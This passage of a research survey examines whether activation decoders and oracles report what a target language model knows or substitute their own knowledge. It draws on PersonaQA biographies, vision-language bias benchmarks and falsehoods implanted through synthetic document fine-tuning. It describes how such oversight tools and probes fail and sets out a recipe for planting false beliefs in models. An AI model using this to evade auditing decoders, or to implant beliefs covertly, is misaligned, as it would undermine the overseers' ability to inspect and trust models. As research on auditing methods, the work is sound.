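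Another proposal, an *ELK contest submission*, made the predictor work from the reporter's answers alone. A human simulator would then lose information and make the predictions worse, provided that some training cases required that information. NLAs use much the same idea, since the reconstructor receives only the written description. If the description gives the day as Tuesday and the target represents Thursday, the rebuilt activation should be slightly off. But the reconstructor is a language model too. On an ordinary training target, it may be able to rebuild any trace of Tuesday in the activation from the word "Louvre", so the description never has to mention the day.

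### Pictures that contradict what a model knows

Vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, fall between a model reading a notice and a decoder reading activations. Most of them convert a picture into vectors that the language model processes alongside its text. But people can check the answer by looking at the picture, which they can't do with an activation.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered pictures of familiar things, for instance by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a fifth leg to a puma. Five commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, they were right 17 percent of the time and gave the expected wrong answer, usually the familiar count, 76 percent of the time. When counting legs in the altered pictures, they were right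 2 percent of the time.

The vectors probably contained the number of legs. Vo and colleagues trained linear probes on the image-processing parts of vision-language models, and the probes predicted the number of legs with 95 percent accuracy. But probing requires access to a model's internals, so the probed models were presumably open ones, not the five commercial ones. Removing the background more than doubled the commercial models' accuracy, to 38 percent, which suggests that a familiar scene had prompted the usual answer.

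Newer models score higher, but their scores vary widely. On the same benchmark, Bytedance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) lists 62 percent for Seed1.8, 51 for Gemini 3 Pro, 30 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22 for GPT-5.1.

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, tested still newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 554 pairs of pictures. They mostly kept the counts small so that few errors would come from difficulty with counting. People got 97.5 percent of the altered pictures right. The 16 models averaged 91.6 percent on the ordinary pictures and 49.5 percent on the altered ones, and in 77 percent of their errors on the altered ones they gave the usual count. Sonnet 5 had the best score on the ordinary pictures, 96.9 percent, but scored only 47.5 percent on the altered ones. An auditor who tested a decoder only on unaltered models could be misled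 in the same way by a high score.

Alzahrani and colleagues then tried several remedies, with the models' reasoning switched off unless stated:

- Warning the models that some pictures were altered raised accuracy by 4.3 points.
- Letting four of the models reason first raised it by 3.8 points.
- Strengthening the open models' attention to the altered part raised it by 3.3 points.

The last result shows that the models had not been using some information they already had. But the gain was small even with the best of twelve settings for each model, so in many of the remaining errors the models may not have had the count in a usable form. The models also gave the usual count more often when a part was missing (64 to 67 percent) than when one had been added (22 to 36 percent). A missing leg gives a model nothing to attend to, and for the same reason a decoder may detect a new belief in the target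 more easily than the loss of an old one.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with prompts that stated the usual fact before asking about a picture. GPT-5 scored 78.3 percent on ordinary pictures and 46.7 percent on altered ones. Making the evidence clearer by cropping or enlarging the relevant part of the picture helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but the scores of several open models barely changed or fell.

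Some alterations cause models little trouble. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured familiar objects and asked three open models questions like "What color is this strawberry?" The models named the altered colour 82 to 84 percent of the time, almost as often as they named the colour of an ordinary object. Recolouring changes the whole object, unlike a small alteration such as an extra leg. When the question was about most strawberries, the models should have ignored the picture, but their accuracy fell from about 85 percent with an ordinary object to between 38 and 47 percent with a recoloured one. The wording of the question made a large difference but did not fully separate the picture from the models' prior knowledge. Asking a decoder what "the model believes" may not fully separate the target's beliefs from the decoder's own knowledge either.

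A formula close to the odds calculation accounts for much of this kind of behaviour. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four small open models a picture and a passage that supported different answers. They blurred the picture and replaced words in the passage to weaken each source by degrees. Their formula is

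s = β_T · e_T + β_V · e_V + π

Here s is the log odds of the passage's answer over the picture's. π is the same quantity when the model sees neither source, so it represents the model's own belief. e_T and e_V measure how far the passage and the picture each move the odds when shown alone. The fitted weights β_T and β_V allow for a model that gives a source more or less influence than it had alone.

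Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on cases with at most one weakened source, then predicted new cases in which both were weakened. The formula explained 69 to 86 percent of the variance, depending on the model, while a rule that the model follows the more decisive source explained 45 to 61 percent. The models therefore seem to blend their sources, and a small change in either source can flip an answer. For one model reading documents, a slight blur switched its preference from the picture to the passage.

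According to the formula, a decoder can override an activation because the activation contains little evidence (a small e) or because the decoder gives that evidence too little weight (a small β). Choosing a better layer or token could fix the first problem, but the second probably requires different training. Vo and colleagues found some evidence that training can help. Two models trained explicitly to count scored 36 percent on their altered pictures and gave the usual answer less than half as often as the five commercial models.

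An activation decoder may receive only a single vector, whereas a vision-language model receives many from a picture. Decoders also learn from far fewer examples. Both differences suggest that decoders will answer from their own knowledge more often than vision-language models do, but we can't infer the size of the effect from results on pictures.

### Six predictions

The following predictions concern a target with implanted falsehoods and a decoder that hasn't learned them. They apply only where a linear probe finds the falsehood in the activation, because otherwise the decoder may have had nothing to read. Tests should also record the probability the decoder assigns to each answer because, as Bersia and Gaintseva point out, an oracle can give the right word a fair probability without ever writing it.

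1. The more confident a decoder is in its own answer without an activation, the less often it will report the falsehood. The prediction fails if the rate stays the same at every level of confidence while the probe finds the falsehoods equally clearly. Researchers would have to compute confidence from the decoder's probabilities or from repeated answers. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that asking an oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal.

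2. Decoders will miss falsehoods about famous subjects more often than falsehoods about obscure ones, and their wrong answers about famous subjects will mostly be the true fact. With invented subjects, wrong answers should be scattered guesses, except where a name suggests an answer, as it can in the PersonaQA biographies. If decoders miss just as many falsehoods about invented subjects as about famous ones, the main problem is poor reading and not override.

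3. More activations will reduce override only if the added ones carry the belief. Li and colleagues could reconstruct the target's input accurately from a whole layer's activations but less well from a single one. Extra activations that carry only the topic should therefore make the decoder surer that the text is about the Louvre, and surer of Tuesday. It would count against the prediction if topic-only activations helped as much as those in which the probe finds Thursday. Since repeating a passage can make a model follow it more, a fair test would also inject one activation several times.

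4. Decoders will report the falsehood more often when the question names both candidates ("Tuesday or Thursday?") than when it is open. In tests with secret words, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp got higher accuracy from every oracle by scoring a list of possible answers than by letting it write freely. But naming Thursday also suggests it. If Thursday gains as much with activations from the unaltered target, the question has supplied the answer and the prediction fails. The order of the options can matter too, so the test should ask in both orders and average the results, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) did.

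5. A larger decoder will improve more on invented subjects than on famous ones, because it reads better but also has firmer beliefs about famous things. Equal improvement on both would refute this. The overall effect on famous subjects could go either way. In Vo and colleagues' tests, larger models of two families gave the usual answer more often, while in most of the families that Alzahrani and colleagues tested they gave it less often. Li and colleagues used decoders of about 8 billion parameters and left the question of size open. Because a decoder is normally a copy of its target, a test would also have to keep the change in the decoder's size apart from the change in the target's.

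6. Fine-tuning a decoder on altered targets, whose beliefs differ from its own, will reduce override on alterations it has never encountered. The same number of extra examples from unaltered targets will help less, and may eventually make override more common, as examples answerable from memory did in Goyal and colleagues' experiments. The prediction fails if both kinds of example work equally well, or if the benefit is limited to the falsehoods used in training. Researchers should also check the decoder on unaltered targets, since it might learn to avoid true answers instead of learning to read.

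## Tests of whose knowledge a decoder reports

Testing the six predictions requires a target and a decoder whose knowledge differs. Li and colleagues built such pairs to study whether decoders convey privileged information, and presented their results in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They began with the facts that researchers already used to test decoders, and checked whether answering correctly required any access to the target.

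### Answering without the activations

In these tests, the target reads a snippet of text that mentions a subject, for instance "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin". The decoder receives the target's activations and must complete a phrase such as "The official currency of". Li and colleagues used six kinds of fact, including athletes' sports, the makers of products and the constellations of stars. They accepted an answer if the right word appeared within its first 20 tokens. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the snippet and the question as text, without activations.

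With Llama 3.1 8B, this text-only model and a decoder trained on the LatentQA data both averaged 64 percent accuracy over the six kinds of fact, while Patchscopes averaged 38 percent. With Ministral 8B, the text-only model averaged 68 percent, the LatentQA decoder 61 percent and Patchscopes 27 percent.

The LatentQA decoder beat the text-only Llama on athletes' sports (84 percent against 76) and playing positions (66 against 59). But the 20-token cutoff may explain a lead of this size, because the text-only model is a chat assistant that often takes longer than that to reach its answer, while the decoder was trained to be brief. The Patchscopes figure is also unstable. Its average rose from 38 to 49 percent when Li and colleagues reran the same experiment one input at a time instead of in parallel.

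A tie between the decoder and the text-only model on this benchmark doesn't show whether the decoder worked from the text. Any model that knows the coin comes from New Zealand can answer "dollar", so the decoder needs nothing from the target beyond the snippet. According to Li and colleagues, such a test can detect whether processing has removed information about the input, but not whether the target has added knowledge of its own.

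A decoder can also take its answer from the wording of the question. When Li and colleagues asked about New Zealand's currency and added that it "must be" the shekel, the LatentQA decoder agreed that it was "indeed the Shekel". It rejected the forint when they suggested it more tentatively. They noticed that it rejected wrong suggestions more readily for very familiar subjects, such as the United States, than for less common ones, such as Ukraine. This fits the finding from studies using text that firm beliefs are harder to displace.

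### Rebuilding the text from the activations

Unlike a decoder, the text-only model was given the snippet itself. To test whether a decoder could recover the snippet, Li and colleagues trained separate models on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct text from its activations. Given the layer 15 activations of every token, such a model reproduced snippets that were not in its training data almost word for word, with a score of 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording.

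The best score from the last token's activation alone was only 13. The rebuilt sentences kept the structure of the originals but changed the details. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

Li and colleagues then gave the rebuilt text and the question to an ordinary Llama. With text rebuilt from all the activations, Llama averaged 64 percent, the same as the LatentQA decoder. With text rebuilt from one activation, it averaged about 31 percent. Patchscopes scored 38 percent with 32 attempts at each activation, but averaged about 10 percent with a single attempt.

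These results show that text inversion is possible and is enough for this benchmark, but not that the decoders work that way. Barez and colleagues repeat the concern in their survey of the field. Newer training data don't necessarily address it. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), the instructions for generating questions require that both answers "must be supported only by the supplied text". A decoder that does well on such questions can evidently recover what the target read, but the questions don't test whether it can report anything only the target knows.

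### Invented biographies

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues taught targets about people who don't exist. Their data set, PersonaQA, describes 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews about each person, and the researchers fine-tuned the target on these roughly 36,000 texts. They made three versions:

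- In the original version, the attributes fit the names. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket.
- In the shuffled version, the names stay the same but the attributes belong to other people. Mohammad Aziz now comes from France and likes skiing.
- In the fantasy version, names and attributes are both invented. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

The decoder learned none of these biographies. During the test, the target read only "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the decoder had to name his country, favourite food and so on from the activations. The table shows the percentage of the LatentQA decoder's answers that were correct for Llama. For shuffled targets, the third column gives the percentage that matched the original attributes, which those targets had not learned.

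| Attribute | Original version | Shuffled version, shuffled answers | Shuffled version, original answers | Fantasy version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 72 | 3 | 94 | 0 |
| Food | 19 | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| Drink | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Music genre | 33 | 6 | 49 | 0 |
| Sport | 29 | 8 | 36 | 0 |
| Board game | 42 | 1 | 42 | 0 |

In the original version, where the target's country fitted the name, the decoder named the right country 72 percent of the time for Llama and 100 percent for Ministral. Its accuracy fell to 3 percent for Llama and 1 percent for Ministral when the country no longer fitted the name. The original version alone might suggest that the decoder was reading the target, because the text-only models scored only 36 percent and 3 percent. But those models often refused to answer or ran past the 20-token limit, so they were a poor comparison.

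The decoder mostly answered Pakistan for a target trained on 500 texts placing Mohammad Aziz in France. Its answers matched the original countries 94 percent of the time when the target had learned the shuffled countries, and 72 percent when the target had learned the original ones. It is unclear why the second rate was lower, but it should have been higher if the decoder had been picking up much of what the target had learned.

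### Was France in the activation?

Li and colleagues conclude that decoders rely too much on their own knowledge, even when it conflicts with the knowledge in the activations. The experiment clearly shows that the answers followed the names rather than the biographies. But the decoders' knowledge overrode the activations only if the activations supported France, which remains uncertain.

The target may not have retrieved the country, because processing "My name is Mohammad Aziz" doesn't require it. Li and colleagues checked that the fantasy targets had learned their biographies by having them complete sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from". The targets got between 50 and 92 percent of the answer tokens right, depending on the attribute, while an untrained model got none. This shows that the facts were in the targets' weights, but not that they were in the activations the decoder received.

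"Pakistan" might also have come from the target, which presumably associated the name with Pakistan before its fine-tuning. As in the Louvre example, training may have changed the target's output without changing what it represents, in which case the decoder read it correctly.

The zeros for the fantasy version are not evidence of override either, because the decoder had no knowledge of Gravos Brixuna that could displace the target's. To answer correctly, it would have had to spell "Veloria", a word absent from its own training, using activations from a moment when the target's context did not call for it.

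A smaller test by Li and colleagues suggests that this timing matters. They gave a target that had learned the shuffled biographies a description of one of the people in them, without the name. The text ended with "Their name is", so the target was about to write the first name. They then applied Patchscopes with a decoder that had learned the original biographies, in which those attributes belonged to different people. The decoder gave part of the right name 3 percent of the time from activations at layer 20 and 14 percent of the time from layers 30 and 31. When the target had also learned the original biographies, the rate was zero.

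Knowledge that only the target had therefore reached a decoder with conflicting knowledge, at least occasionally. However, the decoder never gave a full name, and it probably just completed a word that the target had already chosen. Li and colleagues point out that a simpler tool, which converts an activation directly into next-token probabilities, would be enough for that.

### A decoder that knows more than its target

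Li and colleagues next gave the decoder its own knowledge about the fantasy people. They created 200 people with at most ten possible values for each attribute, so that many people shared a favourite sport. They trained the target on facts about all 200. They trained the decoder on facts about 160 of them before training it on the LatentQA data, then tested it on the other 40. They also trained a linear probe on the target's activations for the 160 people and tested it on the same 40.

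In a second experiment, they replaced the target with an ordinary Llama that had learned about none of these people, and used names that they say the decoder knew. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in both experiments. The averages are unweighted means of the six rows.

| Attribute | LatentQA, target knows | LatentQA, target doesn't | Patchscopes, target knows | Patchscopes, target doesn't | Linear probe, target knows |
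|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 20 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 18 |
| Food | 25 | 45 | 35 | 38 | 38 |
| Drink | 33 | 28 | 33 | 34 | 30 |
| Music genre | 23 | 23 | 47 | 42 | 20 |
| Sport | 15 | 26 | 34 | 35 | 25 |
| Board game | 28 | 28 | 43 | 50 | 20 |
| Average | 24 | 27 | 35 | 37 | 25 |

Both methods did about as well when the target lacked the relevant knowledge, so the scores in the first experiment are no evidence that the decoder was reading the target. Li and colleagues also infer that the decoder was reporting its own knowledge, since a faithful decoder should have scored zero with such a target. But these decoders answer even without relevant information, and a guess among ten values is sometimes right, so the expected score is chance rather than zero.

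A random guess among ten values is right 10 percent of the time. The decoder can do better because it has learned from the biographies which values are common. If a quarter of the people share a favourite food, naming that food every time gives 25 percent. The published scores don't show how common each value was, so an average of 24 percent could come from reading, recall or informed guessing. The test also covered only 40 people, so each person accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

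If the decoder had been answering from its own memory in the second experiment, it should have scored much higher. Before its training as a decoder, the model got 97 percent of the answer tokens right for sport and 93 percent for food on the people it had learned about. When it read a target model that lacked this knowledge, it named the right sport 26 percent of the time and the right food 45 percent. It may have failed to recognise the names, or the later training may have damaged its memory, but the sport score, at least, looks more like guessing than confident recall.

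Patchscopes has an additional advantage. Li and colleagues inserted each activation at every one of the decoder's 32 layers in turn and counted the answer as correct if any of the 32 outputs contained it. If each output is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)³²

If each answer has a 1 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 32 independent answers is right is 28 percent. Outputs from neighbouring layers tend to be similar, so the real gain is smaller, but Li and colleagues found that it was still large. They asked an ordinary Llama each question about the shuffled biographies 32 times, without activations. At least one answer was right for 19 percent of the sports and 19 percent of the board games. Patchscopes had scored 24 and 27 percent on these, and they were its only results on the shuffled biographies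 that were significantly better than a single text-only answer.

The linear probe didn't settle whether the activations contained the facts, because it averaged only 25 percent accuracy. For country, the target itself got only 20 percent of the answer tokens right. For sport, the target got 97 percent right, yet the probe found the answer for only a quarter of the people. Either the target didn't retrieve the sport when it read the name, or the probe wasn't good enough to find it. The researchers fitted the probe on 160 people, with 4,096 numbers for each, and ran the fitting procedure for only five iterations.

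This also weakens one of Li and colleagues' broader conclusions, that a decoder may need training on the same data as its target. Training the LatentQA decoder on the biographies raised its score on fantasy people from zero to 24 percent, but it also taught the decoder the ten possible answers to each question. That would raise the score even if the decoder read nothing from the target's activations.

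### Activation oracles on shuffled biographies

The LatentQA decoder learned from a fairly narrow set of questions, so a decoder with broader training might do better. The PersonaQA data were not public, so Karvonen and colleagues built their own shuffled version with 100 people and 50,000 texts. They trained each activation oracle on the unaltered model. They then gave it all the activations from "My name is" followed by a person's name, and asked an open question, such as what the person's favourite food was.

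On three open models (Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B), accuracy rose from about 5 percent for an untrained decoder to about 14 percent for the full oracle. The full oracle reached 35 percent on Claude Haiku 3.5, although oracles with narrower training did about as well. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Claude may have stored the biographies differently, or that the gap may come from differences in how they trained its oracles, such as retraining all of Claude's weights instead of using an adapter.

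These scores are evidence against pure text inversion. The text contains only a name, and in the shuffled version, the oracle's own associations with that name usually lead to the wrong answer. Many values belonged to only three to five of the 100 people, so always guessing one such value would be right 3 to 5 percent of the time. Always guessing a very popular sport would score higher, but 14 percent across all six attributes is probably more than guessing alone would achieve.

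The result is consistent with the claim that decoders usually fail to report what the target has learned. The targets answered more than 80 percent of the open questions correctly, so the oracles for the open models recovered roughly one in six of the facts their targets could state. Karvonen and colleagues correctly write in their ICML abstract that oracles "can recover" biographical knowledge absent from the input, but an auditor who asks one of the open-model oracles about a single fact will usually get a wrong answer.

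Two further comparisons would have made the result easier to interpret. The first is to run the same oracle on the unaltered model, which never learned the biographies. This would show how much of the 14 percent comes from guessing popular values. The untrained decoder can't show this, because it is also worse at answering questions about activations in general. The second is to measure the share of wrong answers that matched the unshuffled attributes. A high share would point to the pattern that Li and colleagues found.

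Karvonen and colleagues argue that even a perfect decoder might not score much higher, citing the 25 percent that Li and colleagues' probes achieved. That figure is weak evidence of how high a decoder could score, because the probes may have been undertrained and the Claude oracle exceeded it, though on different data.

Their other argument is more persuasive. When they reworded the targets' questions to be yes-or-no, such as whether Maria Silva's favourite sport was hockey, the targets' accuracy dropped from over 80 percent to about 55, close to chance. These targets would mostly have failed the strict test for belief that Sun and colleagues used on ordinary models. The targets had learned to produce a biography after a name, which may not require a representation of the person's favourite sport that a decoder could read.

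Even so, the oracles for Llama and Qwen did better than the targets themselves on the yes-or-no questions, where chance was 50% because half of the suggested answers were right. The activations apparently contained information about the biographies that the targets could not use in that format.

### Later tests

Most later work has adopted these tests or their conclusions without repeating the analysis of wrong answers. Bauer and colleagues include a PersonaQA task in their benchmark for oracles, and another that checks whether an oracle uses information specific to the activation or only surface patterns in the tokens.

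*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) has the clearest evidence against text inversion for NLAs. Versions of a model that were hiding different secret words were given identical text, and an NLA trained on the unaltered model named each version's word at 12 to 25 percent of the positions, so the differences in its answers can't have come from the text. But a secret word is an easier case than a shuffled biography, because the decoder has no knowledge of its own about which word is hidden that could interfere with its answer.

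*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) accepts Li and colleagues' finding and acknowledges that its own experiments do not separate the verbalizer's prior knowledge from the target's.

### Decoders from another model family

Li and colleagues suggest testing decoders on unrelated models, since a decoder that shares weights with its target may just continue the target's computation. This avoids that problem, but specific facts are easily lost when activations are translated between model families.

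Their own attempt mostly failed. The Ministral decoder that never got a currency right from Llama's activations averaged only about 8 percent accuracy across all six kinds of fact. It could still describe broad features such as tone. When the target's instructions were to use metaphors from art and design, the decoder reported "a creative and artistic manner". But it named Japan as the country of origin for a snippet about paella, and described a new species of butterfly from Australia for one about a battalion in Vietnam. Li and colleagues acknowledge that inadequate training may be the cause.

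*Universal Activation Verbalizer* used far more training. The researchers first trained an adapter on 469,000 passages to turn activations into input from which a decoder could rebuild the text. They then trained the adapter and decoder to answer questions, using about 950,000 examples. They compared a Llama 8B decoder with a Qwen3 4B decoder on activations from Llama 8B, scoring how closely the wording of each answer matched a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. On questions about specific facts, the Llama decoder scored 0.295 and the Qwen decoder scored 0.265. On classification questions and one-sentence summaries, the Qwen decoder did as well or very slightly better.

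The researchers found the same pattern in other models. Decoders from another family lost most consistently on facts, especially with activations from Llama 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The researchers attribute this to the mismatch between the two models' internal formats, which would matter more for a name or a date than for a topic.

Some of the loss on facts in the tested pairs may also come from the Qwen decoder's smaller size. It had 4 billion parameters, half as many as the Llama decoder and a third as many as the Gemma one. With Gemma 3 4B, which is about the same size as the Qwen decoder, the overall difference between the Qwen decoder and Gemma's own was indistinguishable from zero. When a Qwen decoder with 8 billion parameters read Llama 8B, it scored 0.283 over all tasks, almost the same as Llama's own decoder at 0.286.

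A decoder often gets details wrong even when it reads a model from its own family. Two language models graded answers from a Qwen decoder reading Qwen's activations. On questions about specific facts, they judged 64 to 70 percent of the answers at least partly right about the topic, but only 24 to 30 percent at least partly right about the details. In one case, the text said that Syria had withdrawn security forces from parts of Lebanon, but the decoder described Lebanese forces moving into a refugee camp.

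These experiments provide little evidence about whose knowledge a decoder reports, because the answers were in the text that the target had read. The decoder clearly used the activations, since its answers about facts became much worse without them. But many of the texts were Wikipedia passages about real people and places, and a decoder that recognises a person from the activations can supply the person's profession from memory. The decoder did best on these real people and places. The researchers suggest this is because models represent concrete things more consistently, but the decoder's own knowledge of those things would produce the same result.

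Using a decoder from another model family wouldn't remove that knowledge either. Qwen, Llama and Ministral were all trained on large amounts of public text, and a Qwen decoder would probably also connect Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan. Testing it would require the shuffled biographies just as much.

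## Implanted falsehoods and censored facts

In the invented biographies, the decoder had little information beyond a name. A falsehood about the real world conflicts more strongly with the decoder's own knowledge, because the true fact appeared many times in its training data and it assigns that fact a high probability. The result is also harder to judge, because a target trained to repeat a falsehood may not represent it as true.

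### How to implant a falsehood

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used synthetic document fine-tuning, the method from the Louvre example, to convince models that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F, among other things. The procedure has four steps:

1. Describe, over several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true, including its background and consequences. If the claim is that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, for example, the description should settle whether a year still lasts as long.
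2. Have a language model list types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, think of specific documents of each type, write them, and then criticise and revise them.
3. Put the same short marker in front of every document, and add an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the model tends to bring up the claim in answers to unrelated questions.
4. Fine-tune a chat model to predict all of this text except the marker. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 invented documents and 40,000 web pages.

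In their main experiments, they implanted 24 falsehoods in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The falsehoods fell into four groups:

- Events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. The model has learned nothing that contradicts these.
- Earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV league in 2022. These contradict the training data but not basic knowledge of the world.
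- Subtle technical errors, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Egregious errors, such as the cubic law of gravity.

### How deeply the target believes it

A model could learn to recite "450°F" and still write recipes that use 350°F. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured what they call belief depth: whether the model uses the claim in other tasks, whether it keeps asserting it when challenged, and whether its activations represent it the way they represent true claims. They compared synthetic documents with a persuasive system prompt stating the claim, and with AlphaEdit, a technique that rewrites single facts directly in a model's weights.

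To test whether the models would use a claim, the researchers gave them tasks that depended on it without stating it. For the cake claim, a model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the true or the false temperature better. Both the synthetic documents and the system prompt made models apply most claims in these tasks, while AlphaEdit mostly failed to do so.

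The two successful methods held up differently under the challenges. In one, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Models that had only read the claim in a prompt often gave it up, whereas models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Letting a fine-tuned Qwen3 32B reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference. It could mention that 350°F is common advice and still answer 450°F.

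Egregious falsehoods held up much less well. The model trained on the cubic law of gravity treated it as true or false depending on the task. It used the law to solve physics problems, but when it had to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false.

For the third part, Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate true from false statements about general knowledge and applied it to statements about the implanted claims. For most claims, the probe classified the implanted version as true and the real fact as false. But it did the same for models that had only read the claim in a system prompt, and those models abandoned the claim under pressure. Such a probe may therefore detect what a model is accepting in one conversation, so an auditor can't treat its output as proof of a lasting belief.

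In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether any single direction in the activations could expose the falsehoods. They implanted 20 falsehoods and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and included another 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. The probe classified most of the falsehoods as false, but it missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

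However, a probe could recognise an implanted claim even if the model believed it. Slocum and colleagues analysed the probe and found that it relied partly on how "normal" a statement was. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, so the probe may have picked up a peculiarity of the training text. It also used features for hypothetical situations, which would fit a model that treats the claim as a supposition.

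In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that such questions always have an answer. They argue that a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make her believe anything, and they compare its behaviour to an opossum playing dead. They also found that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes, so a statement that looks like a lie is honest in context. They think fine-tuning a model for the purpose doesn't remove the difficulty, because one still has to work out what the fine-tuned model believes.

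### False facts in the prompt

Implanting falsehoods with synthetic documents requires a new training run for each one. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026) tried to train one model that would believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact in the tag before each document. They then tested the model on facts it had never encountered. On simple questions, the original model acted on a false fact without attributing it to the prompt 9 percent of the time. This rate rose to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after 10,000.

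A model trained in this way might only have learned to play along. To check, the researchers looked for signs of disbelief in the middle layers with a Jacobian lens, a tool that turns an activation into a list of words. For layer l, it computes

word scores = W · norm(J_l · h_l)

Here h_l is the activation, and J_l is a matrix that approximates how a change at layer l affects the last layer. The model's final steps, norm and W, then convert the result into a score for every token. The researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table shows the average count over layers 16 to 28, measured just after the model processed the fact.

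| Model | Fact in the prompt | Falsity words among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on synthetic documents | The falsehood it was trained on | 0.006 |
| Trained on synthetic documents | Falsehoods implanted in other models | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe the tag | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to believe the tag | False | 0.013 |

By this measure, a model trained on synthetic documents no longer shows signs of disbelief at the falsehood it was taught, but still shows them for other falsehoods. The model trained to believe the tag shows them for hardly any falsehoods. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same result, so the signs had not just moved to where the old lens couldn't detect them.

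A low count is still weak evidence of belief. The training had also made the models less likely to register falsehoods in general. When ordinary false statements appeared in the system prompt without the tag, the count was 1.74 for the original model but only 0.31 to 0.34 for the trained ones. When a user twice insisted that the fact was wrong, the model trained to believe the tag stood by the fact in only 47 percent of conversations. The count didn't predict which facts this model would give up (correlation 0.03), but it did so moderately well (correlation −0.37) in a version further trained with a reward for never mentioning the tag.

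The study also found that implanting a single falsehood can change more than one belief. The researchers asked models whether things they had invented, such as "the Ondari River", were real or fictional. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.8 percent, while models trained on synthetic documents about one falsehood gave it 34 percent. A decoder may therefore be right when it reports that one of these trained models accepts some other false claim.

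### What a decoder should answer

These results suggest three possible states for a target trained to say that the Louvre closes on Thursdays. It may fully believe the claim, repeat it while still representing it as false, or hold both beliefs and use one or the other depending on the task, like the model with two views of gravity. For each state, the table shows how an accurate decoder would answer and how one that always overrides the activation would.

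| State of the target | Accurate decoder: "What does the model believe?" | Accurate decoder: "What would the model say?" | Overriding decoder, either question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes Thursday | Thursday | Thursday | Tuesday |
| Says Thursday, represents it as false | Tuesday | Thursday | Tuesday |
| Holds both | Depends on the task | Depends on the task | Tuesday |

As the table shows, an answer of "Tuesday" to the first question could mean either override or a correct reading of a shallow belief. The second question helps in principle, because an accurate decoder would answer "Thursday", but only if the activations contain what the target would say. A decoder might also fail to distinguish the two questions, since its training labels never separated a target's beliefs from its statements.

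Counting answers over many falsehoods doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Let d be the share of falsehoods that the target fully believes, and v the share of those for which the decoder gives the true fact anyway. For the rest, suppose that the target only repeats the falsehood, so the decoder gives the true fact whether it reads or overrides. The total share of true answers is then

T = (1 − d) + d · v

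If a decoder gives the true fact for 60 percent of the falsehoods, it could be reading perfectly (v = 0) from a target that believes only 40 percent of them, or it could be overriding 60 percent of them in a target that believes them all. An auditor has to measure d separately, with tests like those of Slocum and colleagues, before using T to assess the decoder.

The choice of falsehood matters for the same reason. Override should be most common on egregious falsehoods, because the decoder's knowledge of the truth is strongest there. But the target's belief is also shallowest there, so an accurate decoder would often give the true fact too. If decoders missed the cubic law of gravity more often than the story about Roman concrete, either override or shallow belief could explain it.

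Falsehoods about events after the end of the training data have the opposite problem. The target believes them deeply, but the decoder has no knowledge that would override them, and it might even guess them. Slocum and colleagues took surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and made false versions in which the events didn't happen. Even the unaltered model often found the false version more plausible.

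The best candidates are probably false versions of events that the decoder has learned correctly, such as the Dustin Johnson story. For some of these falsehoods, even the stricter probe could not distinguish the target's new belief from real knowledge. If the decoder still gave the true fact while another tool found the falsehood in the activations, override would be the most likely explanation.

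### No direct test so far

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment asking an activation oracle what a target model with an implanted falsehood about the real world believes, or checking whether an NLA's description of such a model contains the falsehood. Such models exist, and researchers have studied them with related methods.

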